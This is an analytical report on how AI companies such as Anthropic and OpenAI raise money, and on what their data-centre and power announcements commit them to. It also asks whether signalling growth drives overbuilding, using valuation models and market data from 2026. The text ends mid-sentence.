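# AI company valuations, the need to show growth, and infrastructure announcements

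## How AI companies raise money and what an infrastructure announcement contains

Companies that build artificial intelligence need enormous amounts of computing, and since 2025 they have announced data centres and power supplies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An infrastructure announcement is a public statement that a company will build, rent or buy computing capacity. It usually gives the size in dollars or in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts of electrical power). Investors have also valued these companies very highly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $15 billion from private investors the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to CNBC reporting cited in 24/7 Wall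 St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

People disagree about whether infrastructure announcements help support AI companies' valuations. Much of the disagreement depends on who the companies are, whose money they spend, and what a company has committed to do when it announces a gigawatt of data center capacity.

### Four kinds of company

AI labs train frontier models, the most capable models available at the time, and sell access to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes two main products: metered access that other companies build into their software, and monthly or annual subscriptions. The labs' largest costs are staff and computing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own large data centres and rent most of their computing from others.

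A private lab raises money in funding rounds, in which a few investors buy new shares directly from it. The valuation is the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares, so the sale of a small stake can set the price of the whole company. OpenAI's $15 billion round was for a little over 1% of the company. Rounds can also be much larger. Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

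When a company lists on a stock exchange, anyone can buy its shares, and its valuation changes by the minute, whereas a private valuation can stand for months. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two days before trading began. The company would keep the proceeds from about 801 million new shares, and existing holders would keep the proceeds from about 24 million of their own. Anthropic expected a price of $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and that the shares opened at $111.50 before falling to about $95 that afternoon.

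Because labs grow so fast, they and their investors often talk about run-rate revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), a run-rate of about $46 billion. Its revenue for the whole first half was $16.3 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, a run-rate of about $19 billion. A run-rate used as a forecast assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest pace.

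Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Oracle and Meta, though Meta runs its data centres mainly for its own apps. All are publicly traded. For years they paid for buildings and servers with profits from their older businesses. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

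The Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projected that the five companies' capex would pass $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The companies are borrowing to cover the difference. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describe a shift towards debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). In one week around the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion in debt and new shares, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры*, 2026).

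Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, are newer companies that rent out AI chips. They have no older business to draw on, so they borrow heavily, and lenders want to see signed customer contracts first. Contracted backlog, the value of signed sales that a company has not yet delivered, is therefore an important number for them. Hyperscalers report it too, as "remaining performance obligations".

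Chip suppliers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the processors and leave most of the manufacturing to factories in Asia. Carpinelli and colleagues call the business an oligopoly with high margins, and those margins pay for its growth. The suppliers also back their customers, as Broadcom did when it guaranteed most of the debt financing a set of chips for Anthropic. The four kinds overlap a good deal. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

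### What a gigawatt contains, and who pays for it

A gigawatt announcement covers a site, a building, a power supply, and chips and the equipment around them. Van Nieuwerburgh put the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Five such campuses would draw a gigawatt and cost $41 billion, with $11 billion for buildings, $2 billion for extra power infrastructure and $28 billion for computing equipment.

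Other estimates range from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and some of the difference depends on who is estimating. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Investing.com compared the brokerage Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion with Nvidia's $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein took to include future, more expensive chips. Foxconn, which assembles servers, later estimated that a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation would cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

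The cost per gigawatt also depends on what the gigawatt covers. The research institute Epoch AI models a site with 1 GW for computing equipment alone, and a chart in the Chinese finance portal 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026) puts the initial investment at nearly $38 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's gigawatt is the site's total power draw, including cooling, which leaves about 0.83 GW for computing. On Epoch's definition, the $41 billion becomes roughly $49 billion, so the two estimates are further apart than they look. Epoch also assumes that the grid supplies all the power, and a site with its own gas plant would cost more. A fair working figure for current chips is between $40 billion and $50 billion.

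The company announcing a project often pays for very little of it up front. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much debt, none of it borrowed by Anthropic. A company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to construct buildings at five sites, which they rent to Fluidstack, a data centre operator that supplies Anthropic. The building loans come to about $10.6 million per megawatt, close to the construction cost of $11 million per megawatt in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, though loans seldom cover the whole cost.

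Hyperscalers tend to buy the computing equipment with their own money, while outside investors finance much of the building and power, often using debt to cover 70% to 80% of the cost.

The costs also come at different times. Land costs only $13 million a year in Epoch's model, out of about $8.5 billion. Sites are scarce because they need a large power connection and permits, but even the extra power infrastructure is only about a twentieth of Van Nieuwerburgh's total. Chips make up two-thirds of that total and can be bought later. In its prospectus, Anthropic described its strategy as securing data centre space early and deferring the larger spending on chips. A company can therefore announce a gigawatt of capacity in good faith when it has committed to only a small part of the cost.

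### How firm an announcement is

Companies announce everything from projects they hope to build to purchases they have completed. A useful way to sort these announcements is by what the company would lose by backing out.

| Rung | Cost of walking away | Where it appears in published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Public target | Embarrassment | Nowhere, beyond general statements of plans |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | Usually nowhere; sometimes a warning among the risks |
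| Framework deal with conditions | Whatever the company has already paid; later stages lapse if nobody meets the conditions | The paid part in the accounts, the rest in a note at most |
| Signed lease not yet commenced | Rent for the full term, or a negotiated settlement | A note, until the landlord hands over the building or chips and the lease joins the balance sheet |
| Take-or-pay purchase commitment | The minimum payment for every remaining year | A note on future commitments; the seller counts the same contract as backlog |
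| Money spent | Whatever a resale cannot recover | Capex in the cash-flow statement, then property and equipment on the balance sheet |

Stargate, the $500 billion project that OpenAI launched in January 2025 with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX, began as a public target. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions it alongside another public target, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's hope of eventually adding a gigawatt every week. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would cost more than $2 trillion a year, about three times what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend in 2026.

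Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were installed. Two months later, Nvidia cautioned in its quarterly report that the two companies might never reach a final agreement.

Most of the money in Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic is conditional. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if the two companies reach certain milestones, according to the investment site inter.capital. Amazon's accounts also include a credit facility for Anthropic that opens only as Amazon delivers computing capacity on schedule, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

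The same analysis lists a July 2026 lease under which TeraWulf, the landlord, will deliver about 401 megawatts in Kentucky during 2027 and 2028. The tenant has promised twenty years of rent for space it cannot yet use. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Its capex over the preceding six months was $482 million, so capex includes very little of what a lab that rents has committed to spend. Some of Anthropic's power contracts are take-or-pay and run for twenty years, with annual price increases and no cap on the fuel costs it bears.

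The hyperscalers' quarterly capex is the clearest example of money already spent. Their full-year figures are still partly forecast. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its estimate for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

A contract's label doesn't show how firm the commitment is. In May 2026 SpaceX, which rents out chips as well as launching rockets, agreed to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75 billion, a twelfth of the headline figure.

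### Why the totals do not add up

Several companies count the same data centres in their figures. The data centres in Anthropic's $50 billion announcement appear as the chip company's debt, the loans of five project companies, the rent Fluidstack owes its landlords, the rent Anthropic owes Fluidstack, and revenue for the firms that sell the chips. Adding these up counts one set of data centres four or five times. Amazon's capex and Anthropic's promise to buy more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon also overlap, because Amazon buys the servers that Anthropic then rents.

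Deals also run over different periods. The Amazon purchase covers ten years, or about $10 billion a year. The SpaceX contract had less than half the headline value but cost $15 billion a year. Inter.capital's $145 billion total combines the ten-year Amazon purchase with the SpaceX contract, which either party could end in three months.

Some totals combine commitments with estimates. Forlini's total for Anthropic, $542 billion to $567 billion, includes $125 billion to $150 billion of chip capacity for 2028 to 2031, which the company treats as an estimate and leaves out of its table of commitments. Global Data Center Hub warns that even the measures inside the filing overlap, and Anthropic's first public version left the total blank. Some deals are hard to find in any accounts. For example, capefearadvisors traced a $6.8 billion contract between CoreWeave and Anthropic to a CoreWeave press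 release but not to any of CoreWeave's regulatory filings.

A company can therefore choose a figure from any rung, over any number of years, and for either kind of gigawatt, without stating anything false. Whether investors give it a reason to choose the largest figure depends on two questions: do the valuations of AI companies depend on showing growth, and if so, does that change what the companies announce, when they announce it and how firmly they commit?

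## How far AI valuations rest on growth still to come

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Some of those profits would come even if the company never grew, and the rest depend on growth. Splitting a valuation into these two parts gives a rough measure of how much growth the company needs to justify its price.

### What growth is worth

A company that earns the same profit every year forever is worth its annual profit divided by the required return, which is the yearly return investors demand for taking the risk. If the company earns $100 million a year and investors want 10%, they will pay $1 billion. Anything they pay beyond that is growth value.

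Growth costs money, so a growing company isn't automatically worth more. Suppose each dollar of new investment earns a yearly return R, and the company wants its profit P to rise by a fraction g every year. Raising profit by gP takes an investment of gP/R, which leaves P(1 − g/R) for investors. That payout then grows at g. For investors who require a return r, a payout growing at g is worth the payout divided by (r − g), so the value of the company is

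V = P(1 − g/R) / (r − g)

where P is next year's operating profit after tax, and g has to be smaller than r.

If the company with $100 million in annual profit grows by 5% a year and earns 20% on new investment, it has $75 million left for investors and is worth $1.5 billion. If new investment earns 10%, exactly what investors require, the payout drops to $50 million and the company is worth $1 billion, the same as with no growth. At 8% it is worth only $750 million. When the return on new investment (R) equals the return investors require (r), the formula reduces to P/r whatever the growth rate. When R is below r, faster growth makes the company worth less, so a company can double its revenue by building data centres and still be worth less than if it had not built them.

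*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies the same rule to AI infrastructure. Each year's AI revenue has to cover the capex spread over the equipment's useful life, the running costs, and the required return on the money tied up. If revenue only just covers these, R equals r and the buildout has added nothing to the company's value.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $41 billion, of which $28 billion is computing equipment and $13 billion is buildings and power. If the equipment cost is spread over five years and the rest over twenty, an owner seeking a 10% return on the whole sum needs a little over $10 billion of revenue a year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. If the chips last only three years, the owner needs about $14 billion a year before those costs.

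### Anthropic at its listing price

Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Over a full year at that pace, revenue would be about $68 billion and profit about $9.9 billion, or $7.8 billion after US federal tax at 21%. If that profit never grew, investors who require a 10% annual return would pay $78 billion for it. That is about 5% of the $1.5 trillion listing price, so the other 95% depends on future growth. The listing price was about 22 times annualised revenue.

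The choice of profit figure matters. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, attributes most of it to the accounting for convertible notes, a kind of debt that turns into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to book the increase as a loss that has little to do with how the business is running.

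The adjusted figure makes the quarter look better by leaving out share-based pay and a $1.96 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without any adjustment, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so there is no profit from which to calculate a no-growth value. The donation charge may not recur on that scale, but share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders. Counting share-based pay as a cost, while still leaving out the donation charge, reduces the no-growth part to about $44 billion, or 3% of the price.

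The 5% figure could also be too low. Anthropic's computing bill includes the cost of training future models, which accountants treat as a current-year expense even though it is partly an investment in growth. A company that planned never to grow could spend less on training, though perhaps not much less, since customers would leave for better models. Leaving out the quarter's entire computing and infrastructure bill, about $9.9 billion, raises the result of the same calculation to an upper limit of $390 billion, about a quarter of the listing price.

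The price also covers the company's cash. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. The listing added roughly $79 billion. The cash held and the listing proceeds together make up 14% of the $1.5 trillion price, and subtracting them would bring the share that rests on growth down to about 81%. But Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so it already has a use for the cash.

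The valuations of large, profitable companies also depend on growth, but much less. Anthropic was worth nearly as much as Meta at $1.5 trillion, according to the BBC comparison in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Meta reported a net profit of $62.4 billion for 2024. At a 10% required return, that profit would support a valuation of around $620 billion with no growth, or roughly two-fifths of Meta's market value. This fraction is approximate because the profit figure is two years older than the price. If growth stopped, Meta's shareholders would still own a very profitable advertising business, while Anthropic's would own very little relative to what they paid.

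### How much growth the price assumes

The formula assumes that a company grows at one rate forever, so it is a poor guide to the growth rate behind Anthropic's price. With a profit of $7.8 billion and new investment earning 20%, a value of $1.5 trillion requires growth of 9.7% a year forever, and a company growing that fast would eventually outgrow the world economy. Analysts of young companies instead assume a few years of very fast growth followed by slow growth.

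Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a June note for the data company PitchBook, estimated how much free cash flow (cash left after running costs, taxes and capex) Anthropic would need in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. With a required return of 12% and growth of 3% a year after 2030, it would need $120 billion to $135 billion. That would take $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue if 30% to 35% of revenue became free cash flow.

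Scaling up Rolfes's range in proportion to the listing price gives about $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030. Google's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, or about $510 billion a year. Buyers at $83 a share were therefore paying for a company that would have more revenue in 2030 than Google has now, unless it was much more profitable than Rolfes assumed. Rolfes's optimistic case, with margins well above the present ones, gave a value of $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, and the listing price is in the upper half of that range.

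A simplified version of the calculation shows how the value changes when growth is lower. Revenue starts at $68 billion and grows at a constant rate for five years, while Anthropic puts all its cash into growth. After that, 32% of revenue becomes free cash flow, which grows at 3% a year. The required return is 12%.

| Yearly growth for five years | Revenue at the end | Value today |
|---|---|---|
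| 60% | $711 billion | $1.48 trillion |
| 50% | $515 billion | $1.07 trillion |
| 40% | $365 billion | $0.76 trillion |
| 30% | $252 billion | $0.52 trillion |
| 20% | $169 billion | $0.35 trillion |

Growth of 60% a year gives roughly the listing price. Growth of 40% a year, which would be exceptional for almost any company of this size, gives about half of it. The table shows why a lab's investors care so much about small changes in the outlook. It doesn't indicate which growth rate is likely, and different margins would change every number in the last column.

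### Growth value is not the same as a bubble

A price that consists almost entirely of growth value may still be fair. Economists usually use "bubble" to mean the part of a price that no plausible forecast of future cash can justify, and that lasts only because buyers expect to resell for more. Wang and Chen use this definition but note that nobody can observe the justified price, so an analyst who finds a company trading far above their own estimate may have found a bubble or may have underestimated the company's growth.

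Wang and Chen therefore propose combining evidence on a company's actual exposure to AI, the valuation its cash flows could support, whether its price has followed an explosive path, the hype and share issuance around it, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. They acknowledge weaknesses in each. For instance, statistical tests can date the start of an explosive price rise but cannot distinguish an inflated price from one that reflects explosive growth in the business. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so such a test would be nearly useless for it. They also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues on earlier industry booms, in which steep price rises made a crash more likely without lowering average returns.

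They think real revenue and high margins support much of the value of the leading chip suppliers and the largest clouds, but they see bubble-like pricing in speculative data centre projects, application companies with thin profits, and highly valued private model developers. They describe the statistical tests without running them, so their judgement rests on other people's evidence. They made it in May 2026, before Anthropic had published any accounts.

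The accounts help answer some of the questions that Wang and Chen suggest asking about a model developer, including whether customers stay and how much revenue is left after paying for computing. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Its computing costs are less impressive. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second, and called the third quarter the real test because a discount on the SpaceX contract would have ended. The third-quarter figure was 58 cents, which is within the range that Rolfes thought the May valuation required, but the improvement had stopped.

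### Expected growth, demonstrated growth and signs of growth

People who say that AI valuations depend on growth can mean different things. They may mean only that prices rest on expected growth, which the 5% figure confirms and which is true of most young companies. They may mean that prices depend on demonstrated growth, so a lab has to keep reporting higher revenue to hold its valuation. Or they may mean that prices depend on visible signs of growth, such as signed contracts for computing capacity, which a company can produce before any revenue arrives. Valuations give a company a direct reason to announce more data centres than it needs only in this last case.

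Anthropic's own history is the best evidence on demonstrated growth.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, funding round | $183 billion | $4 billion (July) | 46 |
| May 2026, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026, listing price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | 22 |

The July 2025 figure comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and the May 2026 figure from Rolfes. The two are calculated on slightly different bases, because a run-rate in a fast-growing quarter depends on which month the company uses.

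Between the two funding rounds, the valuation rose about fivefold and run-rate revenue nearly twelvefold. Investors in 2025 paid a very high multiple for growth that had not yet happened. The growth came, and later investors paid less per dollar of revenue. From May to November, the valuation and revenue rose by similar proportions, 55% and 44%. The valuation appears to follow demonstrated revenue, but three data points can't establish much. Anthropic was also signing increasingly large computing contracts over the same months, so the table can't separate the effect of revenue from that of signed capacity.

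Anthropic's third quarter was its first real disappointment. On October 14 it gave investors a preliminary revenue figure of $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and an amended prospectus on November 2 gave the final figures. Revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because Anthropic bought expensive computing on short contracts.

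Mowshowitz put the resulting fall on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's future value, at only about 4%. It should have been much larger if valuations needed growth to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz thought the fall was small partly because everyone already knew Anthropic's models had gone through a weak spell against OpenAI's. It was also small because growth in even the bad quarter was far above what the price required. Growth of 47% a quarter is nearly fivefold a year, while the 60% a year in the table above needs only about 12% a quarter. Investors still didn't know how long such growth could last, and they could learn little about that from one quarter.

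Anthropic then raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and still priced them above its range. The price implied a valuation below the earlier reported target of about $2 trillion that Technopolis News' *Anthropic reportedly prices IPO at $83 a share, above its range* (2026) mentions. AI shares in general had fallen in the meantime, so the slower quarter may explain only part of the difference, or none of it. The prospectus disclosed both the slower growth and the $895 billion of commitments, so the listing price can't show whether the signed capacity reassured or worried investors.

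Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first weeks of trading. The opening trade valued the company at about $2 trillion (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the listing price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Three trading days later they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). On December 4 they closed at $91.88, after rising almost 11% in one day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

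Anthropic reported no new quarterly results in those two weeks, but its valuation moved between about $1.4 trillion and $2 trillion. In the simplified model, that is the difference between expecting 58% growth a year and expecting 70%. Demonstrated revenue seems to anchor the price over several months, but over days or weeks the price depends on opinions about future growth.

### Margins, cash and interest rates

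Growth may explain less of AI companies' valuations than is often assumed. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) attributes the fall in the company's value after its listing to rising yields on US government bonds, a profit gap and the company's two classes of shares, none of which is news about revenue growth. As early as June, CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble for a second day* described investors who had stopped rewarding AI spending and begun demanding proof that it would pay off.

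The simplified model supports this objection up to a point, since margins and interest rates have large effects on the value. If 22% of revenue becomes free cash flow instead of 32%, the value in the 60% row falls by 31%, slightly more than if growth drops to 50%. If the required return rises from 12% to 13%, the value falls by 14%, about the same as if growth drops from 60% to 55% a year.

Interest rates matter this much, however, because the profits are so far away. The same one-point rise in the required return takes only about 8% off the value of a company that isn't expected to grow. A lab's sensitivity to interest rates comes largely from its growth value, so it is odd to treat the two as alternative explanations. Margins are more independent of growth. A lab can grow as fast as anyone hoped and still disappoint if competition forces prices down, and Anthropic told investors that price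 cuts and discounts had already cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

Cash matters most to companies that depend on borrowing. The sell-off in autumn 2026 helps to separate the effect of cash from that of growth, because it hit companies in very different financial positions.

US technology shares reached a record on October 6 and then slid, with a sharp one-day fall in late October after several companies updated their capital spending plans. The biggest drop came on November 5, two days after midterm elections in which voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to limit data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

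The Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gives the falls by company during that day's trading:

| Company | Fall on November 5 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 15% | Sells chips for new data centres |
| Nebius | 15% | Neocloud, borrows heavily |
| CoreWeave | 12% | Neocloud, borrows heavily |
| Nvidia | 9% | Sells chips for new data centres |
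| Amazon | 2.5% | Hyperscaler with large older businesses |
| Alphabet | 2% | Hyperscaler with large older businesses |

AMD, a chip supplier, fell as far as the neocloud Nebius and further than CoreWeave, which suggests that a shortage of cash was not the main worry. If it had been, the neoclouds should have fallen much further than the chip suppliers, which do not need lenders to stay in business. The companies that fell most all had future sales that depended on other people building more data centres.

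Chip shares lost a tenth of their value or more that day because capital spending, though still rising, looked likely to rise more slowly later. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data centre capacity that the US was expected to add in 2028. Dan Ives, a technology analyst described as usually bullish in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026), still expected capital spending by the big technology companies to pass $1 trillion in 2027. But he now thought its growth would peak that year, not in 2028 or 2029, and that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US. Up to 20% could take much longer to get through regulation.

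CoreWeave and Nebius had lost half their value or more since October 6, and Reuters traced doubts about neocloud financing to a rise in US interest rates late in the summer. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Chip suppliers are also partly exposed, since some of their customers pay with borrowed money. It seems that fears about growth set off the November 5 fall after higher interest rates and tighter lending had already weakened the companies that depended most on borrowing.

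Anthropic, by contrast, priced its shares above its range only thirteen days after the sell-off, and they rose 17% on a day when the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. It had the cash that the neoclouds lacked, and its revenue was growing nearly fivefold a year even in its slow quarter. Investors were still willing to pay almost entirely for future growth, provided the company had already shown a good deal of it and did not need a lender's permission to continue.

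## The case that announcements are made to support valuations

Investors who pay almost entirely for future growth need a way to judge it. Critics of the AI companies think investors now use infrastructure announcements for this, and that the companies make them partly for that reason.

Critics often describe AI companies' energy plans with the word "bragawatt". According to the New York Times reporter Erin Griffith, people in the energy industry began using it more than a decade ago for the output of solar and wind projects that nobody was ever going to build. Waldemar Szlezak, head of infrastructure at the private equity firm KKR, applied it to AI in a Financial Times column that urged investors to look past the hype to what today's power grid can supply. In her April 2026 article, which also ran in The Star as *How do you measure AI firms’ gargantuan energy plans?*, Griffith argues that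 it matters little how realistic a plan is, because companies mainly want a "splashy headline" that excites investors and makes them look dominant.

These are informed opinions, and no executive in the article admits to such a motive. Griffith also gives another motive, which is to intimidate competitors in a race for scarce power, and reports that executives use "bragawatt" as an insult for each other's projects. Szlezak became chief investment officer of Helix, a $10 billion data centre business that KKR launched with Nvidia and a Kuwaiti state fund, according to Bisnow's *KKR Taps Nvidia, Kuwaiti Fund To Launch $10B Data Center Business*. An investor in that position knows a lot about which projects are real, but also gains if other investors distrust his rivals.

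*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a more elaborate version of the case. A cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's computers, and the spending makes the lab look hard to compete with, which justifies a higher price in the next funding round. An ordinary investor would press the lab to cut costs, but an investor that also sells the computing has little reason to. Grogan calls rising training costs "the engine of the valuation" and argues that even a forecast of higher costs was useful, because it suggested that few rivals could afford to follow.

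Part of Grogan's evidence is timing. Anthropic's valuation rose from $18.5 billion in February 2024 to $380 billion in February 2026, while Amazon was both a large investor and a main supplier of its computing. But Anthropic's revenue was also multiplying, and timing alone can't show how much each factor raised the valuation. Grogan also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reported spending under $6 million to train a model comparable with OpenAI's, as proof that the high costs were unnecessary. That figure covers the final training run of the underlying model and leaves out the research before it. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that the whole financing structure was collapsing. Eight months later, stock market investors, most of whom are not Anthropic's suppliers, valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

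Put step by step, the critics' argument has four premises:

1. An AI company's price depends on how fast investors expect it to grow.
2. Outsiders cannot see future demand, so they read capacity deals as evidence of it.
3. Announcing a deal costs little compared with what a higher price is worth.
4. The people who decide on announcements benefit from a higher price.

If all four are true, a company has a reason to announce more than it expects to need, but it might still be announcing exactly what it needs.

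### Does the price depend on expected growth?

The AI labs' valuations plainly depend on future growth. About 95% of Anthropic's listing price rested on growth still to come, and OpenAI's position is similar. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI presentation forecast that revenue would grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year, according to Financial Times reporting cited by 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is about 35 times the 2026 forecast.

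Small changes in expected growth have a large effect on valuations this high. In the previous section's simplified model of Anthropic, raising expected growth from 60% to 61% a year for five years adds about $47 billion to the company's value. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly that much to build, so announcing one would add about its own cost to the company's value if the announcement raised expected growth by that one point.

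Hyperscalers have much less to gain from these announcements, in proportion to their size, than neoclouds, whose valuations depend mostly on expected growth. The hyperscalers' older businesses already justify a good part of their valuations.

### Do outsiders read capacity deals as evidence of demand?

A lab's managers can see orders under negotiation and test results for unreleased models. If they commit to buying a lot of computing, an outsider can reasonably infer that they expect customers to use it. Outsiders can draw the same inference from suppliers' accounts, because a lab's purchase commitment becomes part of the supplier's contracted backlog. Oracle's backlog grew from about $97 billion to more than $523 billion in a year, and investors suing the company allege that almost all of the growth came from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky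 the OpenAI deal was* (2026).

Whether this leads companies to build too much depends on what investors can see. Bebchuk and Stole (1993) modelled managers who know more than the market and care about the short-term as well as the long-term share price. In their model, managers invest too little when investors cannot see how much a company invests, and too much when investors can see the spending but not how productive it is. Data centres fit the second case well, because outsiders can see a gigawatt campus being built but cannot tell how heavily it will be used in 2029.

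To see where the excess comes from, suppose a new site would earn $2 billion after all costs for a strong firm, which has customers waiting, but lose $3 billion for a weak one. Investors can see the site but can't tell which kind of firm owns it.

If being thought strong is worth only $1 billion, a weak firm won't copy the strong ones, because it would lose $3 billion on the site. Only strong firms then build, so investors are right to take a site as a sign of strength, and no firm wastes money on one.

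If being thought strong is worth $5 billion, as it might be for a company priced almost entirely on growth, a weak firm gains by copying a strong one. The table shows each firm's total gain in billions of dollars, assuming the strong firm would lose $1 billion on a second site because it has already served its waiting customers.

| What the firm does | Strong firm | Weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| Builds nothing, and investors think it weak | 0 | 0 |
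| Builds one site, and investors think it strong | 2 + 5 = 7 | −3 + 5 = 2 |
| Builds two sites, and investors think it strong | 2 − 1 + 5 = 6 | −6 + 5 = −1 |

Weak firms now want to build one site, so a single site is no longer good evidence that a firm is strong, and investors would pay less for it. Weak firms would keep building until only 60% of the firms with one site were strong. At that point, a site would add only $3 billion to its owner's value, just enough to cover a weak firm's loss. A strong firm with one site would then gain 2 + 3 = $5 billion. With two sites it gains $6 billion, because no weak firm can afford to follow. So the strong firm builds the second site, although the site itself loses money.

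Everyone in this example reasons correctly and the strong firm really is strong, but it still overbuilds because its spending has to be too expensive to imitate. A good company can therefore build too much to support its valuation. This explanation is less cynical than Griffith's but in some ways more worrying.

Now suppose investors would accept a letter of intent, and signing one is free. Weak firms then sign as readily as strong ones, so investors learn nothing from the letter and value every signer as an average firm. Signing doesn't raise any firm's valuation, but a firm that refused might look weak, so they all keep signing.

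Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, described this kind of trap for company earnings. Managers in the model can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by neglecting customers. Investors can't see them do it, but they expect it and discount the profits accordingly. A manager who stopped would still get the discount, and would look worse than the rest. Managers go on until the last extra dollar of profit this year costs them

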